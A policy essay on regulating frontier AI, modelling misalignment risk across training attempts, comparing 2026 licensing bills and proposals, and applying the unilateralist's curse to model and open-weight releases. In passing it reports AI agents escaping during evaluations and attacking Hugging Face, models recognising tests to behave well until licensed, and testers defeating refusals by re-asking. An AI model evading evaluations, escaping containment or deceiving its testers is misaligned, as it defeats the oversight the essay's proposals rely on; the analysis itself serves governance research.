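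If all five developers train five generations with a 2 percent risk per attempt, there are 25 attempts and the total risk is about 40 percent. Three licensed developers at 1 percent per attempt would make 15 attempts, for a total risk of 14 percent, which is higher than the unlicensed single project's 9.6 percent. But if the license allowed each of the three only two generations in the same period, the total risk would be 5.9 percent. A license that limits how often developers train can therefore reduce risk more than one that only limits who may train.

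Having a single project doesn't automatically limit the pace of training. AI could speed up the project's work, as METR found it does at Anthropic. If the project used AI to train ten generations of models in the time it would otherwise take to train five, its risk would rise to 18 percent. The project would have less reason to hurry than a company with rivals, but that is part of the argument about racing.

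The risk of each attempt, p, also changes over time. Researchers may learn from earlier models how to align later ones, but more capable models may be harder to control and better at hiding their goals. If p rises steeply with capability, most of the risk comes from the last one or two generations, and a regulator should be strictest about those.

### Whether one misaligned system is enough

The urn argument is about the number of misaligned systems, which matters only if one of them is likely to cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought this was likely because, if one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. People's bodies are fragile, and an AI that could credibly threaten the families of a few powerful people might gain control without killing many. Terrorists often succeed, and biotechnology and autonomous weapons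 seem to favor the attacker.

The commenter admitted that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, but thought that an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one would not help much. The defenses that would surely work, such as destroying advanced computing infrastructure or controlling who uses it, resemble central control of AI.

These are all arguments that attack is easier than defense, so the urn argument in its original form depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that defense is easier, and that when one developer's system is misaligned, the others' aligned systems contain it 90 percent of the time. Each attempt then has a 0.2 percent chance of ending in disaster, and five developers together face a 1.0 percent risk. A single project with nobody to contain its mistakes still faces a 2 percent risk. The two arrangements are equally safe if containment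 works about 80 percent of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair to the single project, which could keep older, trusted models to monitor new ones. Another participant in the exchange still worried more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about misaligned systems in a world that also had powerful aligned ones.

Part of the urn argument holds even if defense is easier. Aligned systems may not contain a misaligned one until it has done serious damage, and more attempts mean more such accidents. If a shared flaw has made every system misaligned, there are no aligned ones to contain the damage. "Defense is easier" also normally means that a defender beats an attacker whose AI is equally good. If recursive self-improvement puts the misaligned system far ahead, the defenders may still lose. In that case, limiting how far and how fast any developer can pull ahead would protect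 people more than limiting the number of developers.

### One success may rescue the rest

Davidson, who did most of the original thinking behind the Forethought note, replied that one responsible developer could improve everyone's chances. It might find a way to align much more capable systems and share it, or produce compelling experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. It might also show that scaling up models cautiously is commercially viable, which would leave other companies with no excuse for not doing the same.

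The formula for the chance of at least one failure can also be used for the chance of at least one success. If each of five developers had an independent 20 percent chance of solving alignment in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. To match that, a single project would have to be more than three times as likely to succeed as each company. Bringing the best researchers together might provide part of that increase.

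The commenter thought the solution had about a 75 percent chance of meaningfully reducing catastrophic risk if it happened, the evidence about 30 percent, and the good example about 20 percent. The commenter's main doubt was whether a company would give a valuable discovery to its competitors. The commenter had seen companies share little alignment research that was useful in products, and did not want the future to depend on that suddenly changing. Davidson accepted that companies might not share, but thought a successful one could also use its aligned AI to find out whether other companies' systems were safe.

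Davidson tentatively concluded that the benefit of one success outweighs the harm of one failure at current levels of capability and for the next few years. Once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world, the balance could easily reverse. Davidson and the commenter could each be right about a different period, in which case the best number of attempts falls as AI improves. A regulator could let many developers experiment with weaker models and allow only a few to do the most powerful training runs. It could also require licensed developers to share alignment methods, which would answer much of the commenter's doubt.

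### How a license to train works

A full licensing system would have six steps. The 2026 proposals include most of them, but none combines them all in this form.

1. **Threshold.** The law defines which developers or models need a license, usually by the computing power used in training and sometimes also by the size of the company.
2. **Risk assessment.** The developer explains to the regulator what it plans to train and what could go wrong. No model exists yet, so the regulator has to judge the plan from tests of the previous model, the scale of the new run, and the company's security.
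3. **Tests.** Independent or government assessors examine the model during and after training for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment.
4. **Decision.** The regulator grants the license, refuses it, or attaches conditions such as a limit on further training.
5. **Inspection.** Assessors check that the developer is training and using the model it described, under the conditions it accepted.
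6. **Revocation.** If the model becomes dangerous or the developer breaks the conditions, the regulator withdraws permission and the developer has to stop.

A developer might need separate permission to start training, to let its staff and other AI systems use the finished model, and to release it to the public. Requiring permission only for release or internal use would be too late to stop a system that escapes during evaluations, as OpenAI's agents did. The law would also have to set standards for containing models during testing. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for this language after the Hugging Face attack.

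Many proposals let a regulator block a model without requiring the developer to get a license. The main difference is that a license requirement makes an unexamined model wait, while a blocking power lets it go ahead unless the regulator finds a danger and proves it. A shortage of examiners therefore delays safe models under licensing and lets dangerous ones through under a blocking power.

Licensing halves p only if the regulator catches half of the misaligned systems, and the regulator will also refuse some aligned ones. Suppose it tests 100 systems, two of them misaligned, and the tests catch one of those two but also fail 5 percent of the aligned systems. It will refuse about six systems, only one of which is misaligned. Most companies that complain about a refusal will be right, which will make refusals politically hard to sustain. The regulator should therefore investigate further before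 making a refusal permanent.

### Permission without a licensing law

The US government already exercises some of this power informally. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access. In July, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that OpenAI had obtained government clearance to release GPT-5.6. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

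A company can therefore need the administration's approval in practice without knowing what test it has to pass. The administration can use this power quickly, but there are few safeguards against favoritism. How the power is used also depends on the president's views, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Tam notes in *United States* that Congress has yet to pass any of the bills that would create mandatory evaluations or a way to shut down dangerous systems.

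### Anthropic's three proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The regulator would consider biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three risks. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

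In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published at the same time, Amodei left open whether the testing would fall to a government agency or to private organizations authorized and inspected by the government. He wanted safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He also thought governments might need stronger measures, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons.

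The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October set a much higher bar. CNA, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The bill left out automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

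Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading labs have disclosed caused damage on this scale. The power could still be useful because the bill concerns future risk, but the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met the test.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The bar on other federal agencies supports this, since it would remove powers that the executive branch might otherwise try to use. Anthropic had a reason to want the bar because it had just lost three weeks of sales of its best models, and a judge does protect against arbitrary decisions. But a judge could have reviewed the order after the model stopped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable",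 though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to change its bill.

Amodei's November 30 outline went further than both. As Common Dreams describes it, companies would have to assess risks before training and before internal deployment, and the mandatory safety thresholds amount to a license condition for training. The outline would regulate the training attempts themselves, whereas the October draft would mostly regulate their results.

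### Bills in Congress

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and set duties that varied with the developer's size. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that the bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

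Representative Lori Trahan released an outline of a revised version on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would leave stricter state laws in force, whereas the July version would have barred states from adding certain duties. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the outline treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. But the outline contains no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could stop a dangerous model without having told developers what would count as a safe one.

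Two stronger bills appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a true license, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organizations for testing.

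The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet standards set by the government. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, limit the inputs it uses to develop new models, and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. In the urn model, the tests would reduce p and the limits on capability growth would reduce n.

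The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If five developers each trained a new generation every six months, they would make 15 attempts in that time. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one would be 26 percent before the licensing conditions took effect.

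A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would reverse that order. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. The pause would also give the companies a strong reason to help the government build a competent regulator quickly. But the bill would be much harder to pass, and if the regulator was never ready, the pause would become an indefinite ban.

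### California's report

On November 18 California released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. It recommends giving the state the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns when catastrophe is imminent. It also calls for independent monitors inside the labs. Hashim and colleagues think the states have the best chance of acting quickly, and report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. Zvi calls the report excellent in *AI #197*.

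Newsom vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected to its new liability for developers, its rules for cloud computing companies, and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Two years later, a report he had commissioned recommended shutdown orders.

A cap on self-improvement could work without a test for misalignment, since the state would only have to measure how much of the research AI systems did or how much computing power the research used. But California can regulate only companies in its jurisdiction. If a company could move its most sensitive training elsewhere, the cap would reduce the number of attempts the state supervised without reducing the number that took place.

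| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Deployment | The government | A significant risk of catastrophe in one of four areas |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries |
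| Amodei's outline, November | Training, internal use and release | The government | A finding that the model is unsafe, or a missed safety threshold |
| FRONTIER Act | Development or deployment, in the July version | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Release | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Nothing; release needs prior approval |
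| SAFE AI Act | Internal use, release and the pace of development | The Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
| California report | Recursive self-improvement and emergencies | The state | Exceeding the cap, or imminent catastrophe |

### Who benefits from licenses

A license protects the companies that hold it from competition by those that don't. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In November, a public statement against the company, signed by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks among others, accused it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

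Supporters of licensing can reply that the rules would apply to a company only once it had become large. A startup that spent $100 million on research would be far below Anthropic's threshold.

Whether licensing protects incumbents also depends on whether the law limits the number of licenses. If every developer that meets the conditions gets one, newcomers can still join, but more developers means more attempts. If each developer has a 1 percent risk, the combined risk is 7.7 percent for eight developers, compared with 3.0 percent for three. The government can't get the full benefit of having few developers while promising open entry, so it should put most of its effort into reducing the risk from each one.

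Capture can also make rules too weak. The October draft came from a leading developer, set a very high bar for intervention, and let the labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the lab. Government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not have that problem, but the government would have to be able to afford them.

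### A regulator with $10 million

The federal office that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The office has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, which worries people who want its findings to be independent.

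A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, the level in Anthropic's framework, spends a hundred times the office's budget. Amodei himself raises the older objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, arguing that its obligations have to be met in order and depend on earlier steps that the proposal doesn't state. For instance, a regulator can't refuse a license because of a bad test result until someone has developed a good test and trained people to run it.

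Funding is the easiest problem to fix. A license fee of $50 million from each of five developers would give the office 25 times its present budget, and the fee would be small for companies this size. Making the office independent is harder. If it reports to the White House, it may approve a dangerous model because the president likes the developer, or refuse a safe one because he dislikes the developer. Fixed terms for its leaders, published reasons for each decision and appeals to a court would help. Emergency orders could take effect at once and go to a judge within days, which would keep the speed that the October draft gave up.

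Emergency powers may also have wider support than a full licensing system. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". Wiblin sees signs that such measures might attract the large majorities needed to override a veto. However, a kill switch acts only after a misaligned system has been trained, and it works only if someone notices the misalignment in time and the system can't prevent the shutdown.

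### Models just below the threshold

A developer could avoid needing a license by keeping its computing power just under the legal threshold. This matters more as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, ten times the FRONTIER Act's threshold, an equally capable model would take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years and would not need a license.

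Lowering the threshold every year would catch such models, but it would also catch more harmless ones. Adding a test of company size, as Anthropic's framework does, would cover fewer models. But a new company with little revenue that spent $900 million on research could then train a very powerful model without a license. A better law would use computing power to decide who must report to the regulator, and the model's measured abilities to decide who needs a license.

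Developers can also keep training a licensed model, so if the license covered only pre-training, a company could add dangerous abilities later. Inspectors would have to monitor the total amount of training, which is one reason the SAFE AI Act's limits on inputs are useful.

Some companies may not comply. In July, Transformer reported that a release by SpaceX's AI division may have violated California's SB 53, which requires much less than a license would. A regulator could discourage this with fines based on revenue, as Anthropic's framework proposes.

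### Models that recognize tests

A misaligned model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well until it has permission. Anthropic has warned investors that its models may be aware of evaluations, and that this possibility limits what the company can learn from the tests. If awareness reduced the share of misaligned systems that a regulator caught from 50 percent to 10 percent, licensing would cut p only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, and three licensed developers would face a risk of 5.3 percent instead of 3.0 percent.

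Letting developers retake the test makes this worse. Suppose a misaligned model fails half the time, and the developer retrains it slightly and resubmits it after each failure. It has an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three tries, even if the retraining never fixes its goals. Developers may also learn from each failure how to make the model look safe. Licensing rules should therefore require developers to find the cause of a failure before they apply again, and to show the regulator everything they changed.

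A common test can also make failures more alike. If every licensed model has passed the same evaluations, any misaligned models among them will tend to be misaligned in ways those evaluations miss. Regulators could reduce this risk by using several independent testers with different methods and keeping some tests secret.

Besides running tests, evaluators who work inside a company can read records of how a model behaved in ordinary work, where it had less reason to think anyone was checking, and search the training data for rewards that might have taught it to deceive. A model that always fooled them could still get a license. Limits on speed and on what AI may do without human approval are better protection against such a model, because they apply to every system, including those that pass their tests.

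## Release against the judgment of others

Several developers may each have a model ready to release but disagree about whether releasing it is safe. If each can decide alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects all of them, and it is worst when nobody can undo the step. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

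This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good and that their errors aren't biased in either direction. The group still acts too often, because the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts.

This problem is different from misalignment, where each new system carries its own risk. Five developers could all have perfectly aligned models and still disagree about whether criminals would misuse them. Better training methods might align every model more closely with its developer's aims, but they would not settle that disagreement.

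### Five judges and one bad release

Suppose publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, so that the true value of publishing it is −1. Five developers have equivalent models, and it makes no difference which of them publishes. Each estimates the value with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

A developer makes the wrong decision only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 58 percent. If the five decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for publication to go ahead, and the chance of that is about 3 percent.

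The same arithmetic gives the chance of wrongly holding back a release that would be worth +1:

| Rule | Chance that a bad release happens | Chance that a good release doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One judge decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The second row applies to a single project if one person, or one group that thinks alike, makes its decisions. A bad release is then much less likely than with five independent developers, but still about five times as likely as with a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues similarly consider a rule that the tallest person decides, which ends the unilateralist's curse but leaves everyone exposed to that person's errors. A single project could hold a vote among five independent judges, but the improvement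 would come from pooling their judgments, which five separate companies can also do.

A regulator can also be a single judge. Under the bills that would let a federal regulator block releases, a bad release happens only if a developer wants it and the regulator wrongly allows it. If their errors are independent, the chance is 0.58 × 0.16, or about 9 percent. That is lower than with the single project but higher than with the vote, and the regulator could lower it by having a panel decide.

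Developers could also pool their evidence. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so developers who acted on that average would publish the bad model only 1.3 percent of the time. An information-sharing compact would let them pool some of their evidence. But people can study the same evidence and still disagree, and a detailed account of why a model is dangerous may help someone do harm.

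A developer that can't consult the others can still allow for the curse by being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, for projects whose true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two developers should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Four developers who ignored this advice would publish the bad model about half the time, compared with 9 percent if they all followed it. If a fifth developer joined and published whenever its estimate was above zero, the chance would rise to 23 percent. Voluntary caution is therefore a poor substitute for a binding rule.

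Scientists have occasionally pooled their judgment without a law requiring it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines. The microbiologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

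### Judges who make the same mistakes

The 3 percent figure depends on the judges making independent errors. If half the variance in their errors came from a common source, such as a flawed test they all rely on, a majority would approve the bad release about 11 percent of the time. If their errors were identical, a vote would be no better than a single judge.

A shared bias toward release does more damage. If the prospect of revenue makes every developer overrate a release by 0.5, each one favors the bad release 31 percent of the time, and a majority does so 17 percent of the time. Without a vote, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 84 percent. Developers therefore shouldn't be the only judges. Bostrom and colleagues add that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop. They also suggest it may be fair to deny a vote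 to a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

A group can have more votes than independent opinions. A commenter on the critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinions from the same guru. A majority vote would mostly count the guru's opinion many times. The commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A release panel could follow this advice by having its members write down their estimates before they talk to one another.

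Judges will also face pressure. If a president who wants a quick launch pushes every judge's estimate up by 1, a majority will approve the bad release half the time. Pressure can also make judges too cautious, since the public blames officials for disasters but seldom notices a useful model that never came out. Secret ballots would protect judges from both kinds of pressure but make it harder to hold a bad judge to account.

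A deeper problem with the model is that it assumes the judges are estimating one true value. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has argued against concentrating advanced AI in a small number of companies. Someone who agrees with him may see wide distribution as a benefit in itself, while others see it as the danger. Voting is a fair way to settle their disagreement, but it doesn't measure the value of release more accurately.

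### Good releases and useful dissent

The critical essay argues that people who act against the majority usually do good, citing examples such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It also says that the dangers of sharing something like weapons technology are already well understood. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have improved history. They suggest that successful dissenters may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, in which case the curse would have partly offset that deference.

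Most of these dissenters did nothing irreversible that could harm everyone. A release rule can allow their kind of dissent by covering only the release of dangerous models. It should not stop an employee from telling the public that a model is unsafe. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the people with access to them.

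Mistakenly refusing to release a model's weights does deprive people of benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or retire them. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

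But a panel can correct a mistaken refusal by approving the model later, while nobody can take back published weights. So it makes sense to require four votes of five before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, even though the panel would turn down 18 percent of the good releases in the example. A simple majority would be enough for access that a developer can withdraw, and the developer's own judgment is enough for weaker models.

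### Access that a developer can withdraw

Many institutions already deal with the unilateralist's curse by catching mistakes later. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups.

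A developer that offers a model through its own servers can do some of this later checking itself. It can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters and, if necessary, turn the model off. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, the order could work because customers had no copies. Withdrawal prevents further use, but it doesn't undo past attacks or erase what users have saved.

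A developer that publishes the weights loses these options for good. Anyone can copy the model, run it where nobody is watching, and retrain it. The released model may include refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but AISI says users can often reverse this easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that because everyone can see the flaws in an open model, people can also fix them. Fixes can go into the next version, but attackers can keep using the flawed copies they already have.

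Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, and a release rule doesn't stop thieves. The rule also can't bind developers in other countries, and anyone can download the weights they publish.

An official review should therefore be strictest about open weights, but in August 2026 the American one seemed to do the opposite. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework covered cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly did not yet cover open ones.

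### Open releases in late 2026

On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on two desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training and concluded that it met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. It published detailed results in the model card, the document that accompanies the model, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". If outside experts find a serious problem in that report, they will be too late to stop the release.

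Three days earlier, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, but kept its weights private (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15*). So even a company that favors open models withholds the weights of some, but Meta alone decided which.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open models, published a formal rule on December 3. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or servers no longer implies approval to publish its weights. Before publishing a model, the company will test it with server-side protections switched off, since outsiders running it wouldn't have them. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek compares models with the frontier separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall could be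 too dangerous to publish because of one skill.

The policy separates revocable from irrevocable release more clearly than the White House framework does, and it came from a company that had much to gain by continuing to publish model weights. But DeepSeek alone still judges whether a model is safe enough to release. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, DeepSeek may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in some area of risk unless it has documented a margin of safety internally. The report also cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. If DeepSeek publishes as little as its competitors have, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it follows its policy.

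Companies have also held back models that would have run on their own servers. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Scraps Release Of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports one such decision from September. A month earlier, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology writer Siegler compared the mood at the leading labs to a caution flag in motor racing, but noted that there was no formal agreement behind it. Without one, a company that holds back a model leaves the release decision to a more optimistic rival. Siegler mentions Hassabis's plan for an industry standards body, which could pool the companies' judgments if it also had members from outside the industry.

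### How far open models trail

Even if developers keep their best closed models on their own servers, a dangerous ability will reach the public when an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

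The gap between open and closed models looks a little wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests of open models from most of 2025 showed a gap of six to ten months.

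Open models may be further behind than Epoch's general estimate of four months. *how far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps partly because developers train for well-known tests. If that applied fully to Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months. CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

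An American rule that kept closed models closed would therefore gain something like four to eight months before an open model from elsewhere had the same abilities. Stopping a single open release may gain less. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, but Chinese companies already publish strong open-weight models. If another developer would have published an equally capable model two months later, blocking Meta's would have gained two months. The most damaging unilateral release would be the weights of a frontier model, because it would eliminate the whole delay.

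### One release in a world that favors defense

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a model as good. Suppose defenders need six months to fix what a new model can find. If an open model takes six months to catch up, attackers gain nothing from it. If it takes four, attackers have two months to exploit the remaining weaknesses, and if a developer publishes a frontier model's weights on the first day, they have all six. The damage is limited if defense is easier than attack, because defenders eventually catch up, but they may never do so if attack is easier.

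The six months are a guess, and some defenders are much slower than others. Even after a fix is public, users remain vulnerable until they receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and work out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each.

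Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replied that attackers move faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's experience is a better argument for giving defenders access to capable models than for giving it to everyone. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough. A release rule could require developers to offer closed models to hospitals, software maintainers and other defenders first, and to consider publishing the weights only after those defenders have had time to use the models.

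If defense is easier, a mistaken release does less harm, but such releases may become more common. In the example with five developers, suppose good defenses raise the value of a release from −1 to −0.2. A slightly harmful release is easier to mistake for a good one, so the chance that at least one developer publishes rises from 58 to 93 percent. The expected harm still falls by about two thirds, from 0.58 to 0.19. The unilateralist's curse therefore persists where defense is easier, but it does much less harm, which further weakens the argument for making one organization the only judge.

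## Agreements between states

A country that sets up a release panel for its own developers is still exposed to releases by foreign developers. Suppose an American panel works as well as the majority vote of five judges and wrongly approves a harmful release 3 percent of the time. If one foreign developer has an equivalent model and decides for itself, it makes the same mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the two models is wrongly released is then more than 18 percent.

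Licensing has the same gap. If three licensed developers each have a 1 percent risk of misalignment, their combined risk is 3.0 percent. If two unlicensed foreign developers also make one attempt each, with a 2 percent risk per attempt, the total rises to 6.8 percent, so the two unlicensed developers add more risk than the three licensed ones.

A national law also can't assure domestic companies that foreign ones will wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

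### Whether rules at home help a rival

Opponents of regulation stress competition between countries more than any other problem, and some take it as a reason to have no rules. They argue that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, China will get the most powerful AI first. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win and expects to write them later from a position of strength. One of his examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the United States should out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

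Armstrong and colleagues' racing model allows a rough test of this. In a race between one American team and one Chinese team, with µ and enmity both equal to 1 and no rules, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If American law holds the American team to 0.9, the Chinese team's best reply is to raise its safety level to about 0.75, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to get ahead.

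The Chinese team then wins about 64 percent of the time, so the critics are right that the law helps the rival. But the risk of disaster falls from 50 to about 20 percent, and the American team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.32 because its victories are much more likely to be safe. If both countries adopted the same floor, the risk would be 10 percent. A one-sided rule therefore achieves most of the reduction in risk in this example, though the model covers a single race and leaves out any lead that compounds.

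Abiri replies to the critics without relying on a formal model. He argues that giving up safety rules is worthwhile only if a lead gained by moving fast lasts, the rules slow developers significantly, and winning the race adds more to a country's security than racing without regulation takes away.

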